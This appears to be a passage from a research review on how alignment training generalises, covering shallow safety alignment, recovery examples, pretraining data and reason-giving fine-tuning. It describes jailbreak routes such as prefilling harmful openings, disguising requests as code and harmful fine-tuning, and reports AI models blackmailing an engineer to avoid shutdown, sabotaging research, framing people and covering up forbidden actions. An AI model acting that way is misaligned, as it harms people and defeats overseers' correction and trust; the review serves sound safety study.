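The opening words of a refusal have a large effect by themselves. The pretrained version of the model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answers with "I cannot", the rate fell to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%. The model had learned in pretraining that text that opens with a refusal normally continues as one. Safety training could therefore succeed on ordinary tests just by making the model likely to open with a refusal.

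To find out how much else had changed, Qi and colleagues took a set of harmful answers and compared the two models' next-token distributions at each position *k*. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical:

$$D_k=\sum_i \pi_{\text{aligned}}(i\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(i\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(i\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. In terms of the failure-rate formula, training had reduced *P(c)*, the chance that the model starts a harmful answer, much more than *f(c)*, the chance that it carries on once it has started. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, whereas it refused every request without them.

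They trace this to a gap in the training data. People who write SFT examples do not write answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. Reinforcement learning, including GRPO, does not fill the gap either, because a mostly corrected model rarely begins an answer harmfully.

The researchers wrote recovery examples, each with a harmful request, the opening of a harmful answer and then a refusal, and computed the loss only on the refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 of these, along with ordinary requests and the model's own earlier answers to them, which kept the model about as useful as before. Half the time they left out the harmful opening, and otherwise they chose its length at random up to a maximum. The table shows how often the model continued harmfully after openings of different lengths.

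| Longest bad opening in training | After 5 tokens | After 10 | After 20 | After 40 | After 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery training | 42.1% | 51.5% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 47.9% |
| 5 tokens | 3.0% | 8.8% | 30.6% | 41.8% | 40.0% |
| 25 tokens | 0.9% | 2.1% | 6.4% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
| 100 tokens | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

The correction held as far into the answer as the training data covered, then weakened. Extra safety training alone can't explain the result in the last row, because the models in the second row had the same number of examples and still failed often after 40 tokens.

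Contexts can also differ from the training data in ways other than depth. When an attack disguised the requests as code, the original model complied 82.5% of the time, and the model with recovery training still complied 53.5% of the time.

Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on 100 harmful examples. Afterward, the original model gave harmful answers to 88.9% of requests and the recovery-trained one to 55.2%, so recovery training made the correction more durable but far from permanent. (He and colleagues also found that SFT on recoveries from bad beginnings added little durability.) The study by Qi and colleagues covers free samples, triggering contexts and a version of relearning. It has no comparison model that never learned to comply with such requests, and it does not look inside the network for a surviving mechanism, since the divergence compares only outputs.

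In one of its experiments, fine-tuning the original model on harmless dialogue summaries raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. Most of the increase came within the first ten updates. Raising the learning rate gradually over those ten updates kept harmful answers to only 3.8%, and the model summarised just as well. Whether training on unrelated data brings a behaviour back can therefore depend heavily on a routine setting, so it is a poor measure of how much of the behaviour the model had kept.

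### What wrong answers add

Recovery examples put good responses in new contexts, but they don't show the model which other responses are bad. This could matter because training on an example that says Alice is a builder pushes "doctor" down only in proportion to its current probability. If that probability is 1%, the push is 0.01 of a step. Training the model directly to make "doctor" less probable gives a push of one minus the probability, or 0.99 of a step. Aligned data alone therefore pushes least on bad answers that are already rare, which are the ones free sampling misses. But the stronger push doesn't fade as the bad answer disappears, which may be part of why gradient ascent badly damaged Qwen3-4B.

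In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) measured the difference in question answering, not alignment. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 6,615 school science questions paired with the right answers. Its accuracy on new multiple-choice questions rose from 60% to 66%. The right answers became more probable, but the probability of the most plausible wrong answers hardly fell.

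They then trained a second copy of the model on the same questions with *wrong* answers, and chose the option *a* with the highest score

$$\log P_{\text{right}}(a\mid q)-\log P_{\text{wrong}}(a\mid q)$$

where *q* is the question and each *P* comes from one of the two copies. Accuracy reached 81%. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers, which took only eight updates, added nearly 15 percentage points, while doubling the number of right answers typically added less than one. Plausible wrong answers helped most. The method worked about as well when an untrained copy of the model replaced the one trained on right answers.

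A model can't learn much science from a few dozen wrong answers, so Hamdan and Yuret conclude that it already had the knowledge and that the wrong answers helped to bring it out. But wrong answers taken from an unrelated test, such as a phrase about playing the piano, still raised accuracy to 70%, so some of the gain may come from cancelling out how probable an answer's wording is in general.

Hamdan and Yuret's pair of model copies can pick among given options but cannot easily write text. Nothing has been removed from either copy, and the second is now more likely to produce wrong answers. Hamdan and Yuret ran none of the four tests on a bad behaviour. Their result matters here mainly as a warning that after training on thousands of good examples alone, a plausible bad answer to a new question can be almost as probable as before. DPO trains a single model on both good and bad answers, but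 Lee and colleagues found that in GPT-2 it bypassed the toxic ability and left it recoverable.

### Good and bad text in pretraining

A developer who controls pretraining can also try to reduce the misaligned tendencies that fine-tuning has to correct. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this with models of 6.9 billion weights, pretrained on 550 billion tokens, that differed only in their pretraining text about AI. For some models, about 1% of that training text was synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice, such as whether to deceive its developers. The AI behaves well in one set and badly in the other. All the models then had the same post-training, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO.

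Each test question offered an AI assistant an aligned action and a misaligned one. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. For the final column, the assistant was prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Most text about AI filtered out | 31% | 28% |
| Ordinary, plus good behaviour throughout | 9% | 9% |
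| Ordinary, plus bad behaviour throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Ordinary, plus bad behaviour in the last tenth only | 67% | 42% |

The synthetic documents covered the same scenarios as these questions, but the post-trained models ranked in the same order on questions from a textbook that no document had covered. Each row shows results from a single model because pretraining is expensive.

Post-training left large differences in place. This is limited evidence about SFT, because the SFT safety examples mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests, whereas the questions were about deception, power-seeking and similar conduct. An SFT dataset aimed at those behaviours might have reduced the differences.

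The researchers continued training the models on nearly 1.9 million conversations of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. Misalignment stayed close to its post-training level, whereas elasticity would predict a return to the pretrained level. But the data came from collections that the models had already trained on, so the extra training may have changed them little.

After fine-tuning on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice, every model tested became broadly misaligned, including the one pretrained with extra documents about good behaviour. The rates varied, but no pretraining condition made models consistently resistant, and extra documents about misaligned AI did not make them consistently easier to corrupt. The study compares misalignment rates at the end of fine-tuning, so it could have missed a difference in how fast the models became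 misaligned. It therefore tests triggering contexts and, in part, relearning. Its main results come from asking models to choose between two given actions, not from free samples, and it does not examine the models' internals.

The model given text about bad behaviour throughout pretraining behaved better than the one given ordinary text (21% against 34%). *Alignment Pretraining* suggests a link to *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, which reports something similar for toxicity. In that study, researchers pretrained models with a billion weights on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. They then tried several corrections. The table gives average toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for the models' continuations of prompts about demographic groups.

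| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts the network's activations away from a direction associated with toxicity every time the model runs. Strong steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. A fairer comparison is between models whose predictions worsened by the same amount. The model trained with 4chan text still did much better in that comparison, scoring 8.2 with medium steering against 19.8 for the clean model with strong steering.

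The researchers attribute the benefit to a clearer internal representation. A network that has seen few examples of toxicity may represent it in directions that it also uses for other concepts, so reducing toxicity disturbs those concepts too. In a tiny network trained on artificial sequences, the representations of rare kinds of sequence overlapped more with others, and the overlap shrank as their share of the data grew. In the larger models, linear probes detected toxicity slightly more accurately after training on 4chan text.

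For SFT, the final advantage was under two points, and above 10% toxic text it mostly levelled off or shrank. The SFT data was also general instruction data, not examples chosen to reduce toxicity. The large gains came from steering, which is suppression by design, since switching it off restores a model that scores 49.5. The study tests triggering contexts, including openings chosen to provoke toxic text, but it does not retrain the corrected models on toxic data or test whether internal mechanisms for producing toxic output remain.

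The two pretraining studies can both be right, because a model can behave worse at first and still improve more with correction. In both studies, bad text made the pretrained model worse, but later training improved it more than it improved a model pretrained without that text. Adding good text is a separate change, which the toxicity study did not test. Many of the documents about well-behaved AI also show an AI considering a misaligned action and rejecting it, so the model learns what misconduct looks like along with the decision against it. Filtering removes both, which may be why it helped less than adding good documents.

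None of this makes bad pretraining data safe in general. When the documents about misaligned AI appeared only in the last tenth of pretraining, the model was still at 42% after post-training, worse than with ordinary text. But in the synthetic language, late bad data was easier to correct than early bad data. The results may differ because fine-tuning in the synthetic language directly taught the rules the bad data had broken.

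On the mixture account, toxic text from a distinctive source should create a bad component that is easy to tell apart from the rest, which makes it easier to turn down but also easier for a cue to bring out. The toxicity study is only a limited test of this worry. Without steering, adversarial prompts succeeded about equally often against both models, 82% of the time against the one trained with 4chan text and 80% against the one trained without it. With strong steering, the rates were 38.5% and 46% (77 and 92 of 200 prompts), a difference that could easily be chance.

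### Examples that give reasons

Developers who cannot repeat pretraining can still change what the corrective examples teach. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which consisted of chats, while the scenario cast the model as an agent that could use tools. They argue that when safety training does not cover a situation, a model falls back on what pretraining taught it about how AIs behave, much of it from science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude.

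They fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured misbehaviour in three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Fine-tuning data | Size in tokens | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with responses that reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
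| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first dataset is the most direct form of SFT on aligned data. About 10,000 transcripts showed the assistant passing up a chance to misbehave very like the ones in the test, and two-thirds of the misbehaviour survived. Responses that also explained the choice worked far better. (These were explanations written for the user, not hidden reasoning.)

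In the advice data, the user has the dilemma and the model only talks about it, so the examples look much less like the test. Training on this data matched the best test-like dataset with 1/28 of the tokens. It also did better on a separate automated audit of many other situations, where training on test-like scenarios had not reduced misalignment. Released models show the same contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on test-like scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods.

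Claude had rewritten each answer in the dataset to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how the model should behave and why. Without that step, the advice format only reduced misalignment to 19%, barely below the starting point. The content of the answers evidently mattered more than who had the dilemma.

A plausible reason is that a network can learn a bare refusal to sabotage a rival as a fact about stories with rivals. An explanation adds many more tokens to predict, and these connect the refusal to considerations, such as honesty, that also arise in other situations. In Ren and Sutherland's terms, this would raise the kernel between the training examples and distant situations. Kutasov and colleagues do not measure this, and say they lack a full explanation for several of their results. They also report a bigger improvement when good responses in training followed a system prompt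 that urged the model to be ruthless. As with recovery examples, the model then practises behaving well in a context that encourages it to behave badly.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs, before any fine-tuning on chats. The best mixture reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The advantage lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training also encouraged harmless behaviour, so it does not test whether the models would relearn misaligned behaviour. The study tested a wider range of triggering contexts than most, but the researchers did not retrain the corrected models on bad data or look inside them for a surviving mechanism behind the misaligned behaviour.

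Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used similar documents to vary what models learn before alignment fine-tuning. They trained models on text discussing different specifications of good behaviour, then fine-tuned them on identical aligned data. The models could end up with different values, depending on which specification the text discussed. As with the two curricula in the synthetic language, but now in large models, the same aligned data had different effects beyond the cases it contained.

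*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written at Anthropic seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, gives a less hopeful assessment. It states that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It also mentions attacks by AI systems, including Claude, on real people's computers, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. This assessment is a judgement, not an experimental result, so it does not overturn the percentages above. It still matters because it covers a company's whole training programme, while the successes that Kutasov and colleagues report come from three kinds of scenario and one audit.

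The two accounts are compatible if models can generalise well, but only from unusually well-made data. Even then, the generalisation may be incomplete. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. Adding high-quality examples to the fine-tuning did not eliminate this difference, and Kutasov and colleagues still found it in Opus 4.5.
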